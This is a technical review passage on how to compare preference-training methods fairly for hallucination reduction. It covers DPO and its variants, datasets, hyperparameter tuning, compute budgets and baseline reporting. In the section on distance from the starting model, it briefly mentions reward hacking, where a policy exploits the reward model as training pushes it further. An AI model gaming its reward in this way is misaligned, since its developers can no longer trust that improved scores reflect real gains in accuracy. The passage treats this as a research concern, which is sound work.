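### Three preference datasets on one model

Preference data can cause the same kind of confusion, and here there is direct evidence on hallucination. Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.6-7B with DPO on three published datasets, using 5,000 randomly drawn pairs from each to remove the effect of dataset size.

| Training data (5,000 pairs) | MMHalBench-V (0 to 6) | POPE |
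|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 86.40 |
| RLHF-V | 3.35 | 84.39 |
| VLFeedback | 3.00 | 86.31 |
| POVID | 2.93 | 88.18 |

Higher is better on both benchmarks, and the order of the three datasets reverses between them. RLHF-V, whose preferred answers are human corrections, comes first on the open questions of MMHalBench-V and last on the yes-or-no questions of POPE, where it leaves the model worse than before training. A paper that used only one benchmark could have named RLHF-V or POVID the best dataset, depending on which it chose. The gap between VLFeedback and POVID on MMHalBench-V is too small to mean much, since the benchmark has only 96 questions and the table gives no measure of random variation. RLHF-V's lead over the other two is larger.

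Dataset size also affected the scores. Training on all 80,000 VLFeedback examples instead of 5,000 lowered the POPE score from 86.31 to 81.84. That drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the three datasets at equal size. On the original MMHal-Bench, POVID scored highest when each dataset was used in full (3.16, against 3.15 for RLHF-V). With 5,000 pairs each, POVID fell to 2.93 and RLHF-V rose to 3.25. The POVID paper had also reported the best MMHal-Bench score for its own dataset, without equalizing the sizes.

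It is tempting to read the table as human feedback against AI feedback, because people made the corrections in RLHF-V and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, supplied the feedback in the other two. But the datasets still differ in almost everything else:

- In RLHF-V, the rejected answers came from Muffin and other models, and the preferred ones are the human-corrected versions. The prompts came at first from a dataset called UniMM-Chat, and later versions added other sources.
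- In VLFeedback, twelve models answered prompts from nine datasets, and GPT-4V ranked the answers.
- In POVID, the preferred answers are reference answers from LLaVA's own SFT data. GPT-4V inserted errors into them to make the rejected answers.

A second experiment in the same study shows how much the way pairs are built can affect scores. Amirloo and colleagues kept the preferred answers from VLFeedback but replaced the rejected ones with copies of the preferred answers into which GPT-4 had inserted plausible hallucinations. The score on MMHalBench-V rose from 3.00 to 3.33, almost the level of RLHF-V, without any human labels. The answers in each pair differ mainly in the hallucination, so the model has little else to learn from them. RLHF-V's pairs are also nearly identical apart from the corrections, so much of its lead may come from this format rather than from the people who made the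 corrections.

The researchers also tested whether preferred answers from a stronger model improve results. They trained once with all preferred answers from GPT-4V and once with all of them from LLaVA 1.5-7B, which is generally weaker than the model being trained. The scores on MMHalBench-V were 3.02 with the GPT-4V answers and 3.01 with the LLaVA answers. On the original MMHal-Bench, the GPT-4V answers did better, by 3.30 to 3.03, but the researchers trust that version less because its judge is not given the image. These results are compatible with the finding that GPT-4 answers are better for SFT, since DPO uses the preferred answer differently and the policy may learn little from an answer it would hardly ever give.

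### Why a dataset suits the model that wrote it

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) make this argument in detail in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*. They count an answer as on-policy if the starting model gives it more than a negligible probability, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) > \epsilon$, whether or not the model wrote it. Answers that people or GPT-4V have rewritten often fail this test.

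How strongly DPO learns from a pair depends on a weight that changes during training. With $h(y)$ as before, the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become since the start, the weight is

$$w = \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_l) - h(y_w)]\big)$$

At the start, both values of $h$ are zero and $w$ is 0.5. Suppose the preferred answer is a short sentence to which the starting model gives a probability of only $e^{-100}$. Training raises this to $e^{-50}$ and leaves the rejected answer's probability unchanged. Then $h(y_w)$ is 50, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the weight has dropped to $\sigma(-5)$, or 0.007. The pair has almost stopped influencing the model, yet the preferred answer's probability is still about $2\times10^{-22}$, so the model will not produce it. If the preferred answer instead starts at a probability of 1 in 1,000, its $h$ can rise by at most 6.9. With the rejected answer's probability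 again unchanged, the weight stays above 0.33 even when the model is nearly certain to give the preferred answer.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind RLAIF-V, reach the same conclusion in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*. They use the formula for the best policy, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer with a starting probability of $e^{-100}$ needs a reward advantage of about 10 points to become likely. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers would choose an answer with that advantage in all but one of about 22,000 comparisons.

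The argument shows a tendency, not an absolute limit. Yang and colleagues write that the policy can never learn an answer whose starting probability is near zero, but this is strictly true only when the probability is exactly zero, and a language model gives every text some probability. Even a long description that the model wrote itself has a tiny probability, so no single threshold $\epsilon$ works for all lengths. DPO can also reduce hallucinations by making the rejected answers less likely, even if the preferred ones don't become more likely.

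A dataset built from one model's answers also favours that model because a different model may rarely make the mistakes in the rejected answers. The different model then has less to gain from the same pairs, as with LLaVA-1.5 and the RLHF-V corrections.

OPA-DPO, a method by Yang and colleagues, adds a step before DPO to make corrections easier to learn. The policy answers 4,800 prompts, and GPT-4V corrects the hallucinations with as few changes as possible. SFT on the corrected answers and on reference answers from the dataset then makes both more probable under the policy. DPO starts from this new model. The table shows the share of image descriptions that contain a hallucination on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with detailed object annotations. "DPO only" skips the SFT step but uses OPA-DPO's version of the DPO loss.

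| Starting model | Before | SFT only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 34.7% | 23.2% | 22.6% | 11.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 31.8% | 21.4% | 27.5% | 12.8% |

The paper attributes the difference between "DPO only" and "Both" to on-policy data, but the SFT step also trains the model further on answers that GPT-4V corrected. SFT alone accounts for about half of the total reduction in both models. For the 7B model, DPO removes 12.1 points without the SFT step and 11.6 points after it, so the effects of SFT and DPO seem to add up. The 13B model fits the paper's explanation better, since DPO removes only 4.3 points without the SFT step and 8.6 after it. These results suggest that SFT on a stronger model's answers can be a strong baseline for hallucination, as it was for win rates.

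Yu, Xu and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They had LLaVA-1.5 7B, after a first round of training, write five answers to each prompt. A separate model trained to recognize hallucinations picked a clean answer as the preferred one and a hallucinated answer as the rejected one. They then repeated the training with reference answers from the dataset as the preferred answers, keeping everything else the same. With LLaVA's own answers, 41 of 300 descriptions on Object HalBench (13.7%) contained a hallucinated object, against 73 (24.3%) with the reference answers. The rate before this round was 48.7%, so DPO with the reference answers also reduced hallucinations a good deal, though much less than with LLaVA's own answers.

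This agrees with the RLAIF-V experiment, where the hallucination rate more than doubled when human-corrected answers replaced the policy's own preferred answers. Two groups have found a large effect on the same benchmark and starting model. But neither experiment separates the effect of an answer's probability from the effects of other properties, such as length, style and level of detail, which may also differ between reference answers and the policy's own.

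For tasks other than hallucination, the evidence is mixed. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual training, repeated its pipeline for EuroLLM-9B with answers from another model, aya-3B. DPO then improved EuroLLM-9B by at most 1.7 points, and often not at all, whereas training on its own answers had improved it in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* concludes that the origin of the answers matters and their quality does not, but aya-3B is smaller and its answers may have been worse.

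Sharma and colleagues swapped preference data between Llama 7B and Mistral 7B and saw little change. Mistral's win rate was 71.1% with its own data and 68.5% with Llama's, while Llama's was 45.0% with its own data and 47.6% with Mistral's. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If they built the pairs in their usual way, GPT-3.5 wrote one answer in each pair, so the swap changed only the other answer. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that on-policy data was three times as effective as a fixed dataset for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. It attributes the difference to the stage of alignment, with diverse answers helping a model early on and high-quality answers mattering more later.

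Methods for image models have since adopted the idea. *P²-DPO* (2026) uses the same definition and argument about the shrinking weight, and *HII-DPO* (2026) has the model being trained write both the preferred and the rejected answers. Researchers comparing such a method with an older one on a fixed dataset should train both on the same pairs if they want to compare update rules. If they want to compare ways of building data, they should have each procedure generate new pairs from the same starting model. Reusing an old dataset that another model wrote tests the old procedure under worse conditions than its developers had.

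### Baseline scores from other papers

In many papers, researchers do not retrain the older methods. They list published scores, or download the finished models and test them again. Yang and colleagues mark in their main table which models they retested and which scores they took from three other papers. Retesting gives the models the same evaluation, but their training still differs. In that table, the methods for LLaVA-1.5 7B used between 4,800 and 122,000 training examples and several different sources of feedback.

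Even the scores for the same method can vary between papers. The table below shows hallucination rates on Object HalBench for methods that all started from LLaVA-1.5 7B.

| Method | In the RLAIF-V paper | In Yang and colleagues | In Yu, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 54.5% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| POVID | not listed | 50.7% | 36.7% |
| RLAIF-V | 10.5% | 16.0% | 14.7% |
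| OPA-DPO | not listed | 13.0% | 14.0% |
| Yu, Xu and colleagues' method | not listed | not listed | 12.3% |

Both later papers report a lower rate for their own method than for RLAIF-V, but the RLAIF-V paper reports a lower rate for RLAIF-V than either later paper reports for its own method. Which method is best on this benchmark therefore depends on which paper's figure for RLAIF-V the reader uses. The results for POVID also differ between papers. On AMBER, both later papers report that the untrained model hallucinates in 34.7% of descriptions. After training on POVID, one reports 34.3%, which is almost no change, and the other reports 28.6%, a reduction of about a sixth.

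The differences may come from the model version, the prompt wording or the way the model generates answers. Checking whether two papers report similar scores for the untrained model before comparing their other scores can reveal mismatches, but it would not have caught this one, because the untrained scores agree closely.

A score can also be copied across several papers. The scores for mDPO, another DPO method, are identical in the two later papers, and Yang and colleagues took theirs from the original mDPO paper. Yu, Xu and colleagues warn in the caption of their main table that some results involve other models, preference data and training objectives and are not directly comparable, but readers who look only at the ranking will probably miss this.

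Some recent papers handle baselines more carefully. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) uses one pipeline, with the same judge and the same way of generating answers, to re-evaluate all the preference-training methods it compares. It lists results for RLAIF-V and two other methods only for reference, because their starting models, data and training differ. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) trains its own DPO baseline from the same LLaVA-1.5 7B model as its new method, with the same nominal settings. The preference data still differ, and the paper says its comparisons cannot isolate the effect of any single change.

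### Giving both methods the same inputs

Both methods should start from the same checkpoint (the exact saved version of the model). "LLaVA 7B" is not specific enough, as the results for LLaVA 1.5 and 1.6 show. If one method includes an SFT step, as OPA-DPO does, the other method should also be run after that step. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the SFT step with the difference between the two ways of learning from preferences.

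The prompts and the number of pairs should match too, even when a method filters its data. Yu, Xu and colleagues drop every prompt for which the sampled answers are all hallucinated or all clean. Removing this filter gave them nearly twice as much data but raised the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 13.7% to 19.0%. Such a method needs more prompts and more sampled answers to end up with the same number of pairs. The fair approach is to give both methods the same pool of prompts, report how many pairs remain, and add a run in which both train on equally many. Matching only the number of passes through the data is not enough, because the model trained on the larger dataset then gets more updates, as *Beyond Seeing* points out.

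Both methods need equal access to any stronger model. If the new method uses GPT-4V to label or correct answers, the baseline should get a similar number of GPT-4V calls on the same prompts, in whatever role helps it most. At a minimum, the paper should include a run with plain SFT on the stronger model's answers. If that run reaches the same hallucination rate as the new method, readers have no reason to credit the preference training with the improvement.

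## Training algorithm, tuning effort and compute

A comparison between two methods can be unfair even when both start from the same model and learn from the same preference pairs. Each method needs a learning rate (how much each training step changes the model), a penalty strength and a stopping point, and it scores badly when these do not suit it. Giving both methods identical settings can still be unfair, because a setting with the same name can have very different effects in two algorithms.

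### The same β in DPO, SimPO and PPO

SimPO, a variant of DPO that Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in *SimPO* (2024), works without a reference model. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads and writes), and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should score above the rejected one.

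DPO's $\beta$ multiplies a sum over all the tokens of an answer, whereas SimPO's multiplies an average per token. Suppose both answers in a pair have 200 tokens, and training has widened the gap between their log-probabilities by 0.05 per token. With DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, the number inside $\sigma$ rises by $0.1 \times 200 \times 0.05 = 1$, which lowers the loss on this pair from 0.69 to 0.31. With SimPO at $\beta = 0.1$, the number rises by only 0.005, which hardly changes the loss, and SimPO would need $\beta = 20$ for the same effect.

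Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, found ratios of this size when they tuned both methods. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the best $\beta$ on mathematics was 0.1 for DPO and 20 for SimPO. For Llama 3.1 8B on chat, it was 0.003 for DPO and 1.0 for SimPO.

Even for SimPO alone, the recommended values of $\beta$ vary. Meng and colleagues used 2.0 to 2.5. In *RePO* (2025), results kept improving as $\beta$ rose from 1 to 10, and *Dr. SoW* (2024), which compares ways of labelling preference data, retunes $\beta$ between 10 and 18 for every dataset. According to *ξ-DPO* (2026), the best value depends on how many pairs in the data the model ranks in the wrong order and how many it already separates well, because a larger $\beta$ strengthens training on the former and weakens it on the latter.

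In PPO, $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward model's scores. If another reward model's scores are spread twice as widely, the same $\beta$ restrains the policy half as much. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) shows how much $\beta$ can change one algorithm's results. In its RLHF experiments on helpful dialogue, the average reward falls from 2.56 at $\beta = 0.01$ to 0.76 at $\beta = 0.3$. With the smallest reward models, however, the reward is 1.50 at $\beta = 0.05$ and 0.04 at $\beta = 0.025$, so a value that works with one reward model can ruin training with another.

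Learning rates do not transfer well either. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO did best with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ on Llama 3.1 8B and $3\times10^{-7}$ on Mistral 7B. Another method, APO-Zero, did best on Llama at $3\times10^{-7}$, so a shared learning rate would have favoured one of the two methods.

### What the best of twenty tries is worth

Suppose a method's hallucination rate averages 30% across runs with different settings, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the rates are normally distributed, a researcher who tries 20 settings and reports the best one will report 26.3% on average. A baseline with the same average and spread, run once, has an expected rate of 30%. The paper would then report an expected reduction of 3.7 points, although the two methods are equally good.

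| Number of tries | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lead of the best try over the average (points) | 0 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.5 |

The first few tries matter most. With five tries for the baseline, the false gap shrinks from 3.7 points to 1.4.

Some of the 3.7 points come from luck, such as a favourable seed, and vanish when the researcher trains again with the same settings and a new seed. The rest come from settings that really suit the method, and a fresh run keeps them. If settings alone cause a standard deviation of $s$ and luck alone one of $l$, and the two are independent, the expected lead splits into

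$$\underbrace{1.87\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+l^2}}}_{\text{stays}} \;+\; \underbrace{1.87\,\frac{l^2}{\sqrt{s^2+l^2}}}_{\text{vanishes}}$$

where 1.87 is the expected best of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. With $s = 1.6$ and $l = 1.2$, the total standard deviation is 2, and 2.4 of the 3.7 points stay while 1.3 vanish.

Retraining the chosen setting with several new seeds removes the part of the gap due to luck. It does not remove the 2.4 points that the new method really gained but the baseline could also have gained with tuning. Removing those requires a search over the baseline's settings too. Researchers should also choose settings on separate validation questions, because a setting can score well by happening to suit the test questions, and retraining with new seeds would not reveal this.

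### Counting tries in published comparisons

Meng and colleagues warn that earlier work may have tuned its baselines too little, and they searched learning rates separately for every method they compared. But they tried 12 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO and only three values of $\beta$ for DPO. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 12 tries beats the best of three by about 1.6 points on average.

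The same paper is one of the few with hallucination benchmark results for many separately tuned methods. The table shows TruthfulQA scores, where higher is better. KTO is a variant that learns from single answers marked as good or bad.

| Starting model | SFT | DPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 40.4 | 53.1 | 56.6 | 50.7 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 66.8 | 66.7 | 68.5 | 68.4 |
| Llama-3-Base | 45.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 59.5 |
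| Llama-3-Instruct | 51.7 | 59.0 | 58.2 | 60.7 |

SimPO leads DPO by 1.7 points on both Instruct models. The longer search alone could produce a gap that size if the researchers had selected settings by this score. The six-point lead on Llama-3-Base is harder to explain that way, but on Mistral-Base SimPO trails DPO by 2.4 points. These results do not support a general claim that either method is more truthful.

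*Pre-DPO* (2025) gives an example of a search adapted to each method. It first fixed the learning rate and tried seven values of $\beta$ for DPO and 12 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO, each in that method's usual range. It then tried four learning rates with each method's two best settings. DPO had 15 runs in total and SimPO had 20, a difference that amounts to only about a quarter of a point in the example above.

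Trying the same number of settings for each method is not enough if one method's range is too narrow. When the best value lies at the edge of the range, a researcher should extend the search. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' Qwen experiments, for instance, SimPO's best $\beta$ was 20, the highest value they tried, so SimPO might have done better with a higher one.

Another option is to report how a method performs across the whole hyperparameter search instead of only at its best. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Human Alignment with *PO*, did this for DPO, SimPO and a length-normalized version of DPO, after criticizing papers that compare a tuned new method with a baseline at default settings. With the best settings for each method, SimPO beat DPO in 51.1% of comparisons and lost 47.5%, as judged by a reward model. With settings at the 75th percentile, SimPO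 won 54.3% and lost 44.3%. SimPO therefore has a larger advantage for a developer who can try only a few settings.

This kind of result also depends on the ranges searched. The highest $\beta$ that Ahrabian and colleagues tried was 2.5 times the lowest for SimPO and 50 times the lowest for DPO. A wider range contains more bad settings, which may explain part of DPO's apparent sensitivity.

### What remains after tuning

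Two other studies from 2024 were early attempts at controlled comparison, but each covered only two or three algorithms. Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, and Ivison and colleagues separated the effects of data, training procedure and loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight variants of direct preference training. Within each experiment, all variants started from the same SFT model and learned from the same pairs. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each method, in most cases with several learning rates.

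Some of these methods originally had no $\beta$. Adding and tuning one raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points on summaries, as judged by GPT-4o, and by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval 2. ORPO, which also lacked a $\beta$, gained 7.0 and 3.5 points on the same two tests. A new method could therefore have beaten the original ASFT by a large margin on summaries only because ASFT lacked a tuned $\beta$.

After tuning, seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons on summaries, and ASFT won 87.2%. The gaps were larger with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts. DPO and three other pairwise methods, whose loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, won 19.0% to 21.5%. Four pointwise methods, which push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected one's down separately, won 13.5% to 17.3%. The differences within the pairwise group are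 small compared with the margins of error, which are about two points.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tried different numbers of settings for different methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, they ran SimPO with seven values of $\beta$ and one learning rate, and DPO with six values of $\beta$ and three learning rates. To guard against lucky runs, they also averaged the scores of each method's three best settings on AlpacaEval 2, and every pairwise method still scored higher than every pointwise one. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups, but it could still explain the order of methods within each group.

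In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025) identified seven components that distinguish DPO variants, such as length normalization and the margin $\gamma$, and found four of them useful. When they added the margin to DPO with the best $\beta$, the score on AlpacaEval 2 fell steadily as the margin grew. They suggest that the margin helps SimPO because it stands in for the missing reference model. A component that improves one method may therefore not help another, and testing it on an untuned baseline can hide this.

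None of this work measured how often models trained with tuned methods hallucinate in free text. The results make it less likely that a small change to the DPO loss causes a large drop in hallucination, but they do not rule it out, because a loss that does not affect chat quality could still change how often a model guesses.

### OXRL and the reversal at 7 billion parameters

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared training methods at four model sizes. The study, known as OXRL after its shared codebase, included about 240 training runs. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the training problems, and SFT used the reference solutions.

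Li also included online methods, which generate new answers during training. The best of them was SGRPO, a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each according to how it compares with the group's average. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
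| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

Among the trained models in the table, SimPO scores lowest at the three smaller sizes and highest at 7B. At 1.5B, Li also trained 20 DPO variants (counting DPO itself) with five seeds each. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

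The fact that no variant significantly beat DPO is weaker evidence of equal performance than it may seem. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO and DPOP scored 3.9 points above it, and both differences would be significant without the correction for testing many variants. Li estimates the effect of the loss function at about one point, but the study's results do not rule out a gain of four points.

The settings are a bigger problem for the SimPO results. Li writes that the 20 variants used their published default settings, but the appendix lists $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5. With Li's values, the preferred answer's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected answer's by 5 to satisfy the margin, so its tokens must be about 148 times as probable on average. With Meng and colleagues' values for Llama-3-Base,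 $\beta = 2.0$ and $\gamma = 1.0$, a factor of 1.6 is enough. Li's version of SimPO therefore keeps pushing almost as hard on pairs that the model already separates well as on other pairs.

This could explain SimPO's poor results on the small models, but not its first place at 7B with the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Answer format may explain part of that first place, because the scores in the table count an answer only if it has the expected format. When a more flexible program extracted the answers at 7B, DPO led with 85.0% and SimPO fell to 81.0%, behind IPO and KTO as well. The untrained 3B model rose from 10.7% to 62.9% under the flexible rule, so its low score in the table is mostly due to format.

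Gorbatovski and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the reversal. The researchers tuned both methods for the Qwen2.5-7B base model, and DPO solved 83.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 78.9% for SimPO. Their training data and starting model differ from Li's, but their results show that SimPO does not always outperform DPO on 7B models.

OXRL's clearest lesson for benchmark comparisons may be that the differences between methods nearly disappear when models are tested on datasets they weren't trained on. At 1.5B parameters, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K, the dataset used for training. The gap was 0.54 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and 0.47 points on average on three tests of general reasoning and common sense. Training on mathematics problems may have changed little outside them, so these results do not show that methods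 trained on factual questions would also score alike.

The study is also limited by having a single author and no hallucination benchmark. At 7B, a bug made runs with different seeds identical, so it is unknown how much those scores vary by chance. Li also used LoRA at 7B, which trains only small added matrices instead of the whole model. LoRA and full training gave similar scores at 3B, so LoRA is unlikely to have caused the reversal, but it can't be ruled out.

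Shared settings make another comparison hard to interpret. In *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025) used the same learning rate for Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. GRPO's accuracy on GSM8K was 25.0% at 1.5B, 5.5% at 3B and 72.0% at 7B. They attribute the collapse at 3B mainly to settings that did not suit this size. Another possible cause is the answer format, which the untrained 3B model already had trouble with in Li's study. The two explanations are hard to separate without a run at a different learning rate.

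### Counting the cost of training

Online methods such as PPO and GRPO need more compute per prompt than offline methods such as DPO, because they generate and score new answers at every step. DPO only calculates the probabilities of existing answers under the policy and the reference model.

A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations to read or write a token and about $6N$ to train on it. For a pair of 200-token answers, ignoring the prompt, DPO needs $6N \times 400$ operations for the policy and $2N \times 400$ for the reference model, or about $3{,}200N$ in total. SimPO has no reference model, so it needs a quarter fewer operations. Meng and colleagues measured a run time about 20% shorter than DPO's.

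If an online method samples four 200-token answers instead, generating them takes $1{,}600N$ operations. Scoring them with a reward model of the same size and running the reference model take another $1{,}600N$ each, and training takes $4{,}800N$. The total is $9{,}600N$, three times DPO's. The gap in running time is usually larger, because a model generates tokens one after another, which leaves much of a graphics processor (GPU) idle. In Li's runs at 1.5B, SGRPO took about 2.8 GPU-hours, more than eight times DPO's 0.33.

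Researchers can match methods by different quantities, and each leaves something else unequal.

| Equal quantity | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Update steps, with the same number of prompts per step | Number of answers generated and scored, and time per step |
| Preference pairs or training prompts | Number of passes through the data, and feedback on new answers |
| Total compute, including labelling | Amount of human work, and the number of training examples |

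Mohammadi and colleagues used roughly 1,200 examples for each method. But DPO trained for three passes over its data and GRPO for one, and GRPO generated four answers per question. GRPO also received scores for correctness and format on every new answer, while DPO learned from ready-made pairs. At 14B parameters, a judge model rated GRPO's reasoning 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 and DPO's 0.58. Any of these differences in training could have contributed to the gap, so matching the number of examples is not enough to show that GRPO's update rule is better.

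A useful extra run is DPO on pairs built from answers that the online method generated and scored. If this run scores close to the online method, the fresh answers explain more of the gap than the update rule does.

A developer will care more about total cost, and labelling can account for most of it. A 70-billion-parameter labeller that reads a 400-token pair performs about $5.6\times10^{13}$ operations. One pass of DPO over the same pair with a 7-billion-parameter policy takes about $2.2\times10^{13}$, so labelling the pair takes two and a half times as many operations as training on it. The labeller performs even more if it writes out its reasoning. If humans label the pairs, counting operations leaves out the largest expense, so researchers should compare cost in money instead.

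However, a developer only has to label the pairs once, while every new setting needs another training run. If the developer tries 20 settings on the same pairs, labelling accounts for only about a ninth of the operations. For an online method that scores fresh answers in every run, the computation needed for feedback grows with the number of runs.

Compute and tuning budgets therefore have to be considered together. Li could have trained DPO eight times with the GPU-hours of one SGRPO run at 1.5B. If the standard deviation between settings were 2 points, the best of eight runs would gain about 2.8 points, which would not close the 8.9-point gap to SGRPO on GSM8K. But if an online method led by only two points, the same extra tuning could reverse the result.

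Careful tuning takes a lot of compute, which helps explain why many papers skip it. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days, and Li's study used about 235 GPU-hours, or ten GPU-days. A group without the compute for a full search can still try five randomly chosen settings per method and publish all the results. A group that runs a larger search can also report the average best result over random subsets of five runs, which estimates what a five-run search would have achieved.

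### Hallucination against distance from the starting model

Even well-tuned runs can end at very different distances from the starting model. A low $\beta$ or a long training run moves the policy further, which may reduce hallucinations more but also risks reward hacking and the loss of other skills. If a paper compares one checkpoint per method, the difference in hallucination scores may only reflect that one method moved the policy further.

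Suppose method A hallucinates in 26% of answers at a KL divergence of 10 from the starting model and in 22% at 20, while method B hallucinates in 24% at 10 and in 20% at 20. B is better at both distances, but a paper that reports A's checkpoint at 20 and B's at 10 will show A ahead by two percentage points. Plotting hallucination rate against KL divergence for several checkpoints of each method prevents this mistake.

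The distance a policy moves from its starting model can have a large effect on reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a 2022 RLHF study by Anthropic in which reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. At that rate, quadrupling the KL divergence doubles the gain in reward without any change of method. The hallucination rate need not follow the reward. It may fall at first, then rise once the policy starts to exploit the reward model. Plotting the hallucination rate against KL divergence would show this turning point, which a single checkpoint can miss.

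Gorbatovski and colleagues drew curves of this kind for chat quality. For each $\beta$ they took the best learning rate and plotted the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 against KL divergence. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise methods reached higher win rates than the pointwise ones, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Researchers could make the same plot for hallucination from the runs of an ordinary tuning search, with no extra training.

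A fair comparison measures both methods' distance from the starting model in the same way. KL divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so a policy that writes shorter answers can seem closer to the starting model. In Ahrabian and colleagues' results, SimPO's KL divergence from the SFT model was 20.7% lower than DPO's, but its answers were also 22.9% shorter. Per token, the divergence was only 3.6% lower. KL divergence can also differ depending on whether it is measured on the policy's own answers or on other answers, such as the preferred answers from a held-out dataset that Meng and colleagues used.

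A small distance from the SFT model isn't necessarily good, because it can mean that the policy learned little. Ahrabian and colleagues think this happened in many of their DPO runs. Two policies at the same distance may also have changed in different ways. For example, one may have adopted a new tone while the other dropped false claims. Finding out what changed requires reading the answers, since the curve shows only how much each policy changed.

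## Methods trained for factual accuracy against general-purpose baselines

Many papers compare a new method trained on answers labelled for accuracy with a baseline trained on general preferences, for which labellers chose the answer they liked better. The new method usually also uses a new algorithm, so the difference in hallucination measures the combined effect of the accuracy labels and the algorithm, even if both methods start from the same model and have the same tuning budget.

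### InstructGPT and its two baselines

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about whether a method reduces hallucination, as the 2022 InstructGPT results show. On tasks that had to be answered from the prompt alone, InstructGPT made things up half as often as GPT-3. But a bar chart in the same paper by Ouyang and colleagues shows an even lower rate for the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models, the stage before InstructGPT's final training. The text gives no figure for the SFT models, and the chart pools three model sizes. Compared with the SFT stage, InstructGPT hallucinated more on these tasks, possibly because the researchers prioritized helpfulness in their training data.

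Which method scores higher on TruthfulQA also depends on the prompt. The table shows the percentage of true answers from the 175-billion-parameter models, as rated by specially trained models. Both prompts contained six sample questions and answers. The second prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain.

| Model | Samples only | Samples and instruction |
|---|---|---|
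| GPT-3 | 28.4 | 43.8 |
| SFT | 51.5 | 85.2 |
| RLHF without pretraining text | 75.5 | 94.4 |
| InstructGPT | 71.2 | 61.0 |

InstructGPT beats GPT-3 with both prompts, but it beats its SFT model with only one of them. The version without pretraining text beats SFT with both, so InstructGPT's low score of 61.0% seems to come from the added pretraining text, not from reinforcement learning itself. Much of the SFT model's 85.2% comes from true but uninformative answers.

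### Four runs to separate labels from algorithm

Separating the effect of the labels from that of the algorithm takes four training runs, which combine each algorithm with each kind of label.

| | General preference labels | Factuality labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | The usual baseline | Often missing |
| New algorithm | Often missing | The proposed method |

The next table shows hallucination rates from two imaginary studies. In both, the published rates would be 30% for the baseline and 15% for the new method.

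| Run (invented numbers) | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm, general labels | 30% | 30% |
| Old algorithm, factuality labels | 18% | 28% |
| New algorithm, general labels | 29% | 19% |
| New algorithm, factuality labels | 15% | 15% |

In study A, switching from general to factuality labels lowers the hallucination rate by 12 points with the old algorithm and 14 with the new one, an average of 13. Switching algorithms lowers it by 1 point with general labels and 3 with factuality labels, an average of 2. These averages add up to the published 15-point gap, nearly all of which comes from the labels. In study B, the labels account for 3 points and the algorithm for 12.

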